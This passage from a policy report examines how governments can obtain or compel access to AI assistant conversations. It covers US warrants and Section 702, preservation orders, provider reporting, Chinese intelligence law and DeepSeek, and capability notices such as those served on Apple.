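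People also phrase the same request in many ways, so a search for exact words would miss most relevant conversations. A provider could instead use a language model to find conversations with a similar meaning. This would make a reverse search more useful to police, but it would also return more conversations from people who were curious, writing fiction or worried about a friend.

*Chatrie* shows that the data police obtain can depend on the company that receives the demand. Google first gave police anonymised data on 19 phones near the robbery. The police wanted further data and account information for all 19, but Google insisted on a narrower request, so they settled for more data on nine. Google then identified three users. Location warrants like this one made up more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received. It eventually changed how it stored location history so that it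 could no longer comply with them.

OpenAI's policy offers some protection because it requires a demand for user data to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A request for data on everyone who discussed a protest does not seem to meet this requirement, but OpenAI could change the policy, or a court could order it to comply anyway.

It is uncertain whether a court would do so. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that warrants for everyone's location around a crime scene are unconstitutional "general" warrants, which give officers too much freedom to search. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Chatrie* whether the warrant was valid. Colorado's highest court has held that judges must examine warrants for search history with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching involves free expression. Best Lawyers argues that this reasoning applies even more strongly to prompts. A court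 might still uphold a demand as specific as HSI's, but a demand for everyone who had asked about a march would be much harder to defend.

### How a deleted chat can survive

Police often start by asking the provider to keep a copy of a chat in case the user deletes it. The Stored Communications Act lets them do this without a judge's approval. OpenAI preserves the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks, while investigators apply for a warrant. A user who deletes the chat during that time may not know that OpenAI still has a copy.

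A private lawsuit can force a company to preserve far more. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the preservation order in the *New York Times* case in May 2025 because the newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright claims. It covered deleted and temporary conversations. OpenAI objected that keeping billions of additional data points was unnecessary and disproportionate, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or business customers with contracts under which OpenAI never stored their prompts.

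OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but the company said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the newspaper still wanted it to keep some user data from April to September. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised chat logs. Within three months, the publishers were seeking another 108 million, according to Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). Almost all the users whose chats were in these logs had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

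There is no public evidence that police have used chats preserved for the *Times* case, but a warrant can cover data that a company holds for any reason. In the HSI investigation, for example, if the suspect had deleted his April conversation in early May, OpenAI would normally have erased it by early June. Because of the *Times* case, OpenAI could still have had a copy when HSI obtained its warrant in September.

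### What providers report on their own initiative

Providers also send information to the authorities without receiving a demand. Automated systems look for dangerous conversations, people review some of the results, and the company decides whether to report the user. The Fourth Amendment generally does not restrict a company that searches its own systems for its own purposes. A conversation can therefore reach the police without probable cause or a judge's approval.

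US law requires providers to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit organisation that forwards reports to police, but it does not require them to search for the material. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about 870 for every government request for content it received in the same period.

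OpenAI reported about four times as many pieces of content in those six months as in the second half of 2024. The increase could reflect more users, better detection or more abuse, and the totals do not show how many reports were correct or led to an arrest.

Companies have more discretion over reporting threats of violence, and a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge has made their choices controversial. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them children. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account for violent content in June 2025 but had not told the police. The shooter opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police. The British Columbia government, survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI for negligence.

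These facts make a strong case for reporting more to the police. OpenAI had enough information to ban the account almost eight months before the attack, and the ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. Police can visit someone, check whether they have access to guns and ask for medical help, none of which a chatbot company can do. A warning would have given the police a chance to prevent the killings, though nobody knows whether they would have succeeded.

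Attacks are much harder to predict than they seem in hindsight. After a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a court that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and that the law did not oblige it to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Even rare mistakes would also affect many ChatGPT users. If its systems wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users, they would flag 12,000 people a week. Human reviewers could clear many of them, but only by reading conversations that those users thought were private. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies see millions of chats without users' consent. A mistaken report can also send armed officers to the home of someone in distress,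 and people who fear this may stop talking about violent thoughts.

Christakis found that providers reveal almost nothing about their criteria for reporting people, how many they report, or how often they are wrong, so it is hard to say whether they report too much or too little. The lawsuits probably push them towards reporting more, because families can sue a company that didn't report a user before a shooting, whereas someone police question without good reason may never find out that a company reported them.

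Christakis also points out that a provider could avoid most of these demands and decisions by making itself unable to read users' chats. But then it couldn't notice a user planning an attack, and OpenAI might have noticed such a user in June 2025.

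## Foreign-intelligence powers over assistant providers

A police officer who wants a suspect's chats usually has to convince a judge that they contain evidence of a crime. Intelligence agencies seek other information, such as what a foreign ministry will offer in a negotiation or who supplies a weapons programme, and the laws that govern them often don't require evidence of a crime.

The most important American law of this kind is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed it in 2008 to let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a warrant for each person. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it can continue until March 2027.

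### Section 702, step by step

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes most of the procedure:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It contains the rules for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and searching what the agencies collect.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the certification. It either orders changes or approves collection for up to a year.
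3. The government sends a directive to each provider whose help it wants. A provider can challenge the directive before the court, which can hold it in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.
4. Analysts choose targets, and the provider hands over communications linked to the email addresses or phone numbers that those people use.
5. The agencies keep the results and search them later.

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that the court plays no part in choosing the targets. An official estimate quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) puts the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823. A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad and whose communications it expects to contain foreign intelligence. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that bears on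 US defence or foreign policy, so a trade official who has done nothing wrong can be a target.

Suppose this official opens an account with an American assistant using a work email address that analysts know. If the provider is under a directive that covers the assistant, analysts can request the account's conversations without telling a judge anything about the official. If the official has also connected a mailbox, those conversations may quote emails from colleagues and from Americans. The agencies call collecting Americans' messages in this way "incidental", and the National Security Agency (NSA) has refused to say how much of it there is.

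Section 702 is much less suited to a reverse search. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, reported in 2014 that analysts had to start from an identifier such as an email address and could not use keywords. Under that rule, an agency could not order a provider to list everyone who had asked about a particular missile.

The rules are looser once the conversations are in the agencies' databases, where the FBI can search for an American's communications without a warrant. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These counts may be incomplete. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court found serious problems with the filtering tools agencies use to find people who have communicated with targets.

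Language models could make the counts even less informative. The rules on searching for Americans apply when an analyst enters a name, email address or similar identifier. Just Security notes that an analyst could instead ask a model who is organising a protest, and the model could find someone whose messages never mention the word "protest", without anyone entering that person's name.

### Is an assistant provider covered?

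Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a Section 702 directive. FISA defines the term with a list of categories, two of which come from the Stored Communications Act. Whether that Act covers chatbots is disputed. If a court agreed with Pfefferkorn that it does, it would probably find that ChatGPT's provider has to obey directives. Otherwise, it would have to look at the other categories.

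One category, also in the original law, covers any other communication service provider with access to communications as they are transmitted or stored. Congress added a wider category in April 2024, after the surveillance court and its appeal court ruled that a company was not covered. The *New York Times* reported that the company ran a data centre. The new category includes any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. Congress made exceptions for businesses that are mainly hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants, but not for AI companies.

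An assistant provider seems to fit this wording easily, since it controls servers that receive and store what users write. Its lawyers could argue, as they might under the Stored Communications Act, that prompts to a computer are not "communications". But agents now read and send their users' email, and the words "may be used" cover equipment that could carry messages even if it doesn't now.

The Justice Department told senators in 2024 that it would apply the new category only to the type of company in the court case. This promise is not in the statute, and it would not help an assistant provider that already falls under one of the older categories.

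The government might be able to get chats without going to the assistant provider. Many AI companies rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud businesses are much more clearly covered by these powers. Whether a cloud company could produce readable chats would depend on how its customer had encrypted them and who held the keys.

There is no public confirmation that intelligence agencies have used Section 702 to collect conversations with AI assistants, but they have used it to collect email and other messages from companies that now offer assistants. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 named Google, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft among the companies supplying data under the law through a programme called PRISM. A company that already answers directives about its email service could probably add chats from the same account with little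 technical work.

### Why collection continued after the law lapsed

Section 702 lapsed after Democrats turned against an extension. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* traces their opposition to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Pulte was a mortgage official and Trump loyalist, according to Sledge's (2026) *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

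A transition clause lets "any order, authorization, or directive" remain in force until its own expiration date. The surveillance court's latest approval dates from 17 March 2026, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), and lasts a year. Directives issued under that approval can therefore run until 17 March 2027.

The Congressional Research Service gives little reason to think that providers could stop complying once the law expired, as some commentators suggested they might. The court can still enforce existing directives, and companies that obey them are still protected from lawsuits. In a similar situation in 2008, after a predecessor of Section 702 had expired, the court decided that it could still make Yahoo comply with an earlier directive. Documents released in 2014 showed that the government had threatened Yahoo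 with a fine of $250,000 a day.

A provider that had no directive on 12 June is in a less certain position. It could argue that the clause preserves only what the government had already issued. The government could reply that the clause also preserves the court's year-long authorisation, and that new directives are part of carrying it out. This could matter for newer AI companies, which may never have received a directive for an email or messaging service.

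The court opinion approving the current programme is still secret. The government should have published a declassified version by 13 September. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, sued for its release on 24 November, 72 days after the deadline (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). Members of Congress have received a classified copy, but the public has to follow the renewal debate without knowing exactly what the judge found.

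That debate now centres on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican senator Mike Rounds told Politico the plan was to attach the renewal to the bill before the new Congress arrives in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects "a very different 702" from the next Congress. He supports Section 702 and so wants to renew it this year. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has fought the law for years, opposes renewing it before the next Congress without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement for searching Americans' data.

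As of 18 November, the negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, still treated the question as open.

The government says more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence for the president, relies on information collected under Section 702. Three senior officials wrote to Congress in November that delay would put American lives at risk. The 60 percent figure suggests the programme is very useful, but doesn't show how much of the information the agencies could have obtained in other ways.

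### What the agencies could still use

Without a renewal, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target under Title I of FISA. The application must identify or describe the target, and a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Officials could easily meet this test for a foreign embassy, but would find it much harder for an engineer at a private company who happens to exchange useful messages with people in a weapons ministry.

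Title I also requires far more work. Under Section 702 an analyst can add a target within the approved rules, while a Title I application needs sworn facts, the Attorney General's approval and a judge's decision. The agencies would be unlikely to do this for anything like 350,000 people. They would probably apply for the most important targets and lose this source of intelligence on the rest.

FISA allows some surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but mainly on channels that only foreign powers use, which do not include public assistants.

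The FBI can also send a national security letter, which does not require a judge's approval. The version for communications companies lets it demand a customer's name, address, length of service and certain billing records. A senior FBI official must certify that the information is relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI cannot use the letter to get prompts or answers, but it could learn who pays for an account. It can impose a gag order by certifying that disclosing the letter would cause certain kinds of harm, and the provider can then ask for court review.

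This power doesn't depend on Section 702, and the FBI can use it to investigate Americans as well as foreigners. But it has the same legal weakness as a warrant for chats, because it is also part of the Stored Communications Act. If courts decided that an assistant was not a communication service, its provider could refuse the letter. The FBI might still identify the user through the bank that handled the subscription, since other laws allow similar letters to financial institutions.

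Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, sets the rules for intelligence collection that FISA does not cover, most of it abroad. It lets agencies collect in bulk without naming a target, and no court supervises this collection. Just Security gives the example of SOMALGET, an NSA programme that recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

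The order doesn't force a company to help, so an agency has to get the data by its own means. This is difficult with an assistant's data, because traffic copied from an undersea cable would mostly be encrypted.

In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. The companies had encrypted the connection to the user but not all the links inside their own networks. Google then encrypted those links. An assistant provider with a similar gap would be exposed in the same way, especially if it used data centres in many countries. There is no public evidence that an agency has collected assistant conversations like this.

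The White House could also try to expand these powers without Congress. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to find other ways to monitor its targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. An order could direct agencies to collect more abroad, but it probably could not replace the power to make American companies cooperate, which came from a statute.

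### Users outside the United States

Section 702 allows the US government to target a ChatGPT user in Paris but not one in Texas, even if both users' answers are generated in the same building. The US Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad when he had no substantial connection to the United States. The proposed warrant requirement for FBI searches would not protect foreigners either, since it covers only Americans' communications.

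OpenAI usually requires an Irish order before disclosing European users' data, which gives them some protection from foreign police. But the US government could avoid this requirement by secretly serving a Section 702 directive on the American parent company. If the parent can access the European data, it may have to choose between obeying the directive and complying with European privacy law, which restricts transfers to foreign authorities. Users would be unlikely to learn of its decision either way.

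In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, ruling that Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it. President Biden responded in 2022 with an order requiring intelligence collection to be necessary and proportionate. The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from people in approved countries. A lower EU court accepted these arrangements in September 2025.

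The Data Protection Review Court gives users less protection than its name suggests. It is part of the US executive branch, and a president could change the executive order that authorizes it. Someone who complains never learns whether an agency collected their data, only that either the review found no violation or the court required a remedy. People in countries the US has not approved, such as India, cannot use this process.

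Most foreign users will never be targets, since ChatGPT alone has thousands of times as many users as the programme has targets. The risk is much greater for officials, diplomats, defence engineers and people who write to them. An assistant that drafts letters and summarises documents is also very useful to these people.

### China's duty to assist, and what is known about DeepSeek

Chinese law is broader and gives companies less room to object. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request such help. Neither article requires a judge's approval. The 2021 Data Security Law adds a more specific duty to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect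 national security or investigate crimes.

Lawyers disagree about how much legal force Article 7 has on its own. Some see it mainly as a general statement of principle, because it says "in accordance with the law" and sets out no procedure or penalty of its own. The Chinese government says it has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. This offers foreign users little reassurance, because handing over chats to state security can be legal in China.

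American companies can also receive secret, binding demands. But they can challenge them before a judge, as Yahoo did, and the US government publishes some statistics about its surveillance. Chinese providers have no comparable independent court, and foreigners have no official count of how often Chinese agencies ask for data.

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, became the main test of how these powers apply in practice when its assistant topped app charts in January 2025. Its privacy policy at the time said that it stored personal data on servers in China and collected data including prompts, uploaded files, chat history, IP addresses and typing patterns. The company could therefore give the authorities readable conversations without adding anything to the app.

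Researchers soon found other places the data could go:

- Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It had more than a million log entries, some of which contained chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem.
- NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, found that the iPhone app sent some device and registration data without encryption. It also sent data to a cloud service owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.
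- Feroot Security found code on the web login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. The Associated Press reported that researchers saw no such transfer when they tested logins in North America, although they could not rule it out for other users.

Some of the firmest evidence comes from South Korea's privacy regulator, which found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, along with device and network information, to a ByteDance affiliate in Beijing without proper consent. DeepSeek said it had used the affiliate's service to improve security and the user experience, and stopped sending the prompts in April 2025. The finding proves that a second company in China received users' prompts, but not that either company passed them to a government agency.

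The strongest public allegation of state access came from a senior US official, who told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance network. The official may have had secret intelligence to support this, but outsiders could not check it. The US government was also competing commercially and militarily with China over AI, so its word alone does not prove the claim.

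Several governments acted against DeepSeek without waiting for proof that it was being used to collect intelligence. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after it replied that European law did not apply to it. South Korea had new downloads suspended for about two months. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because of its data transfers to China. Australia, Taiwan, the Czech Republic and some US states banned it from government devices or systems.

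The device bans are easy to defend. Civil servants can use another assistant, and a government would be careless to let them send drafts to a provider that a rival state can legally force to hand them over. But the bans don't protect private users, who can usually still install the app on their own phones.

Moving the servers out of China would help only partly. Alibaba, for example, offers its Qwen models to foreign business customers from Singapore, which also puts the data under Singapore's laws, but staff in China might still be able to access it. Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, largely because employees in China could remotely access Europeans' data and the company had not shown that the data was adequately protected there.

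DeepSeek's models carry much less of this risk than its app. The company publishes the model files, so a German hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending any patient data to Hangzhou. If the hospital instead rents the model from an American cloud company, the Chinese authorities have no obvious power over that company, but US intelligence agencies may be able to serve it with a directive.

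## Orders to change a product so that it can be searched

A disclosure order is only useful if the company has readable data to hand over. If it doesn't, a government can use a capability order to make the company create or keep a means of access. Officials then usually need a second order, such as a warrant, to collect a particular person's data.

A capability order can change a product for everyone who uses it, including people no agency will ever investigate, whereas a warrant for a suspect's chats affects the suspect and the people they write about. The main disputes so far have been over encrypted phones, messages and backups, but some assistant providers now plan similar protection and could face similar orders.

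### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI found an iPhone that the husband had used for his county job. The county owned the phone and agreed to a search. Apple had already handed over some older backups from iCloud, its online storage service. But investigators didn't know the passcode, and the phone might make its data unreadable after ten wrong guesses.

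In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to produce a special version of the phone's operating system. It had to:

- stop the phone from wiping its data after ten wrong guesses
- let a computer enter the guesses, so that nobody had to type them by hand
- remove the pauses that Apple's software added between guesses.

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so a computer could have tried them all in under an hour. The FBI couldn't write this software itself, because iPhones run only operating systems that Apple has digitally signed. The judge allowed Apple to lock the software to this one phone and keep it on its own premises.

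The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the government needed its help. The Justice Department said all three factors supported an order against Apple, since it had made the phone, could easily do the work, and was the only company that could sign the software.

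Apple answered that Congress had never given courts this power. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), required telephone carriers, but not companies like Apple, to build in wiretap capabilities. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, but it worried more about the requests that would follow. The Manhattan district attorney said his office alone had 175 iPhones it could not open.

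Apple also argued that the order violated its right to free speech. American courts had treated computer code as speech, and the government wanted Apple's engineers to write and sign code that Apple considered dangerous. The government replied that the software would perform a function on one phone and convey no message to the public. The free speech argument was probably the weaker of Apple's two, because courts have mostly protected people who want to publish code and allow governments to regulate what software does.

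No appeals court decided the question. In late February a judge in Brooklyn, James Orenstein, refused a similar request concerning a drug dealer's iPhone, reasoning that the All Writs Act could not supply a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The day before the hearing in the San Bernardino case, the government asked to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not explored all its technical options before going to court.

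In 2018 the US government tried to make Facebook wiretap encrypted voice calls on its Messenger service. Reuters reported that a judge in California refused to hold the company in contempt, but the court kept the reasons secret. American law therefore remains unclear on how far a judge can go in making a company rewrite its product.

### Australia's three levels of help

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, explicitly lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help or order it to help in a way it already can. The Attorney-General can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires the company to build something new. The communications minister must approve the notice, but no judge has to. Agencies still need a warrant to read content wherever another law requires one.

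The Act forbids notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or stop it from fixing one. It defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology", and excludes a weakness introduced only into technology connected with a particular person. Even in that case, a notice cannot make the company do anything likely to endanger the security of other people's information.

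The San Bernardino software shows how hard it is to decide whether a weakness is systemic. An official could say that it wasn't, because the software affected only one phone. Apple could reply that an engineer could make it work on any similar phone by changing a few lines of code, so its mere existence endangered everyone who owned one. The answer depends on how securely Apple could guard the software, and the Act doesn't settle that question.

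In the law's first seven months, police reported seven voluntary requests and no compulsory notices. These figures leave out the intelligence agencies. The power may also have had more effect than the figures suggest, because a company may agree more readily to a request when it knows that an order could follow, and the Act protects companies from civil lawsuits over the help they give.

### What a British notice can require

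Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows the Home Secretary to give a company a technical capability notice if she considers it necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision. The notice prepares the company to carry out warrants and other authorisations, but does not itself let anyone read a user's data.

Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the likely cost, the number of users and whether the work is technically feasible. A company that receives a notice must comply, and the Act bans it and its staff from revealing the notice's existence or contents without permission. The notice lasts two years unless the Home Secretary renews or varies it.

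*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list the obligations a company may face. It may have to be able to start intercepting a person's communications within one working day of receiving a warrant, and to send copies to the authorities in near real time. It may also have to remove encryption that it, or someone acting for it, has applied.

The duties to send copies quickly and to remove encryption apply only where this is "reasonably practicable". The government can argue that a company controls the design of its app and so could practicably have kept a key. The company can answer that the user's device applied the encryption, so there is no key to hand over. If the government is right, a notice can stop a company from offering end-to-end encryption at all.

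A company can ask for a review, in which a Judicial Commissioner and a board of technical experts examine the notice. The Home Secretary normally has 180 days to complete the review, according to *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025). Under a 2024 amendment, the company may not make changes during the review that would reduce the authorities' existing access.

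Under the Act, the Home Secretary can also give a notice to a company outside Britain and require it to do things in other countries. She can enforce the notice in court against such a company only if it concerns interception or communications data, such as who contacted whom and when. She cannot enforce a notice to help the authorities hack into equipment this way.

### The notices to Apple

Apple normally holds the encryption keys to most of the data its customers store in iCloud, so it can read that data in response to a warrant. Users can turn on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys for backups, photos, notes and files on their own devices. Apple still holds the keys to their iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

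The *Washington Post* reported on 7 February 2025 that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to this protected data. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the notice reportedly covered users worldwide. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. Apple said it had never built a backdoor and never would. If a notice was the reason for the withdrawal, Apple could not have confirmed this publicly.

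Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears cases about British surveillance. Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals brought a separate claim. The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025.

The order also caused a dispute with the United States. President Trump compared it to something one would hear about in China. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But on 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users. Privacy International notes that "British users" could mean citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

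That month, the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple filed another claim in July 2026. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* describes it as a challenge to the new notice. The government still would not confirm that any notice existed.

On 19 November 2026 Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges hearing the case, confirmed that Apple had received such an order. British judges usually defer to ministers on what would damage national security, but here the evidence contradicted the Home Secretary's claim that officials had consistently refused to comment. According to Stanciuc, the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers. The judges also noted that anyone could find out whether Apple had received an order by asking Google's chatbot.

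The government had allowed Apple to brief the US Vice President and Attorney General about the matter, though two American legislators said in a letter that the government had forbidden the company to discuss it with Congress. The Home Secretary also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done harm, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

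The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. They agreed that publishing all the material would damage national security and will decide later which details can be published. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

Apple's challenge has five grounds. One concerns whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and another concerns whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. The ground about security matters most for other companies, including AI providers. If Apple wins on it, the government could still require companies to help with warrants but might not be able to forbid a design that prevents the company from accessing its customers' data.

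Even a full hearing may not produce an answer. Martin (2026) points out in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the government can withdraw or settle the case if it would rather not reveal more. The American case against Apple also ended before a court ruled on the main question.

New British users still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found that people who already have it will eventually need to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had set no deadline by 19 November. Liberty (2026) cites an estimate of about 40 million iCloud users in Britain. Most of them probably never turned the feature on, so their data is no easier to read than before, but they can no longer choose to protect it better.

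### The case for keeping access

The British government says terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not be able to operate beyond the reach of the law. A judge can approve a search of someone's home, car or parcels, and ministers see no reason why online data should be different. They also say that strict safeguards apply and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems.

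The government also describes its demand as modest. Apple has helped British police and intelligence agencies for years, and a spokesperson said the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". On this view, Apple changed the arrangement by introducing a product that made warrants useless, and elected governments and independent judges, rather than company boards, should decide whether that is acceptable.

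This argument is serious because stored photos and messages can show who abused a child or planned an attack, and sometimes police have no other evidence. Designing a product to defeat every warrant affects victims as well as customers.

But the comparison with searching a house is incomplete, because a judge who approves a search does not make every builder keep a key to every house. The democratic argument also does not fit well with how the government used its power. Parliament passed the Act, but members who asked whether ministers had used it against Apple could not get an answer.

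Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, defended access in more detail in a 2018 essay for Lawfare. They wrote that agencies should seek access only in exceptional cases, should not expect it every time, and should never have unlimited access to users' data. They also said the public needed enough information to judge any scheme.

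Their best-known suggestion concerned encrypted group chats and calls. The company that runs the service usually controls the directory that links each person to their devices and encryption keys. With a warrant, it could add the authorities to a suspect's conversation and stop the suspect's app from announcing the new participant. The conversation would still be end-to-end encrypted, but the authorities could read or hear it because they would be participants.

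Levy and Robinson compared this to an old-fashioned wiretap, in which an engineer attaches clips to one person's line and no one else's. They thought it would interfere less with other users than weakening the encryption would. They expected the details of any such scheme to become public, but doubted that criminals would switch services as a result.

Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp and dozens of other organisations and experts rejected the idea in an open letter in 2019. Users of an encrypted app rely on it to show who can read their messages, and this scheme would require the app to deceive them. Every customer's copy of the app might also have to contain the code for hiding a participant, which a mistake or a dishonest employee could turn on for the wrong person. ANOM copied messages to a hidden recipient in much the same way, but it did so for every user, whereas GCHQ's officials wanted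 a warrant for each target.

### Salt Typhoon and the security case

Opponents of capability orders say that a system built for the authorities can also serve anyone who breaks into it. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders took over interception software in Vodafone Greece's network and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the product that Greek authorities would have used to operate the software.

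The larger example is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2024 that the group had broken into several American telephone and internet companies and might have had access for months to the systems the companies used for court-approved wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

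Even without recordings of any calls, a list of wiretap targets could tell China which of its agents the FBI had discovered. American officials responded by advising people to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, although the FBI had complained about such encryption for years.

Defenders of lawful access can reply that the hackers also exploited unpatched routers and other ordinary weaknesses, and that public accounts don't show they got in through the wiretap systems. Call records would have been at risk without any surveillance law, because carriers keep them for billing and to run their networks. A government can also respond to a breach by requiring better security for interception systems.

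They can add that Apple already holds the keys for customers who use its standard protection, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen those keys on a large scale, so a careful company can apparently guard them well. A British notice that merely kept this arrangement in place would add no new weakness, but it would prevent customers from removing the existing one.

Interception systems attract skilled attackers, and some have succeeded, but this doesn't show that every access system will fail. The danger grows with the number of companies that must build such systems, because many have weaker security than Apple. It also depends on what data the system can reach. A breach of a telephone wiretap system might expose calls made while the intruder was present, but a breach of an assistant could expose years of conversations and the contents of a connected mailbox.

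### What an order could change in an assistant

Most assistant providers can already read their users' chats, so a government doesn't need to make them weaken their products' security. An order to change the product would become useful if the provider deleted chats too quickly, had no convenient way to copy them as users typed, or had designed the system so that even the provider couldn't read them.

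No law obviously lets an agency keep everyone's deleted chats. In the United States, police can make OpenAI preserve what it already has on a particular account, but the Justice Department advises them not to use that power for messages that don't exist yet. In the *New York Times* case, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats under the court's power over evidence in a lawsuit. An intelligence agency can't invoke that power simply because old chats might be useful.

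British data retention notices cover only communications data, according to the government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025). A notice could make a provider keep a record that someone used an assistant at 9 a.m. from a particular internet address, but not what they asked. A technical capability notice might cover the text, but the Act ties it to helping with warrants and other authorisations, so it is poorly suited to making a provider store everyone's deleted chats.

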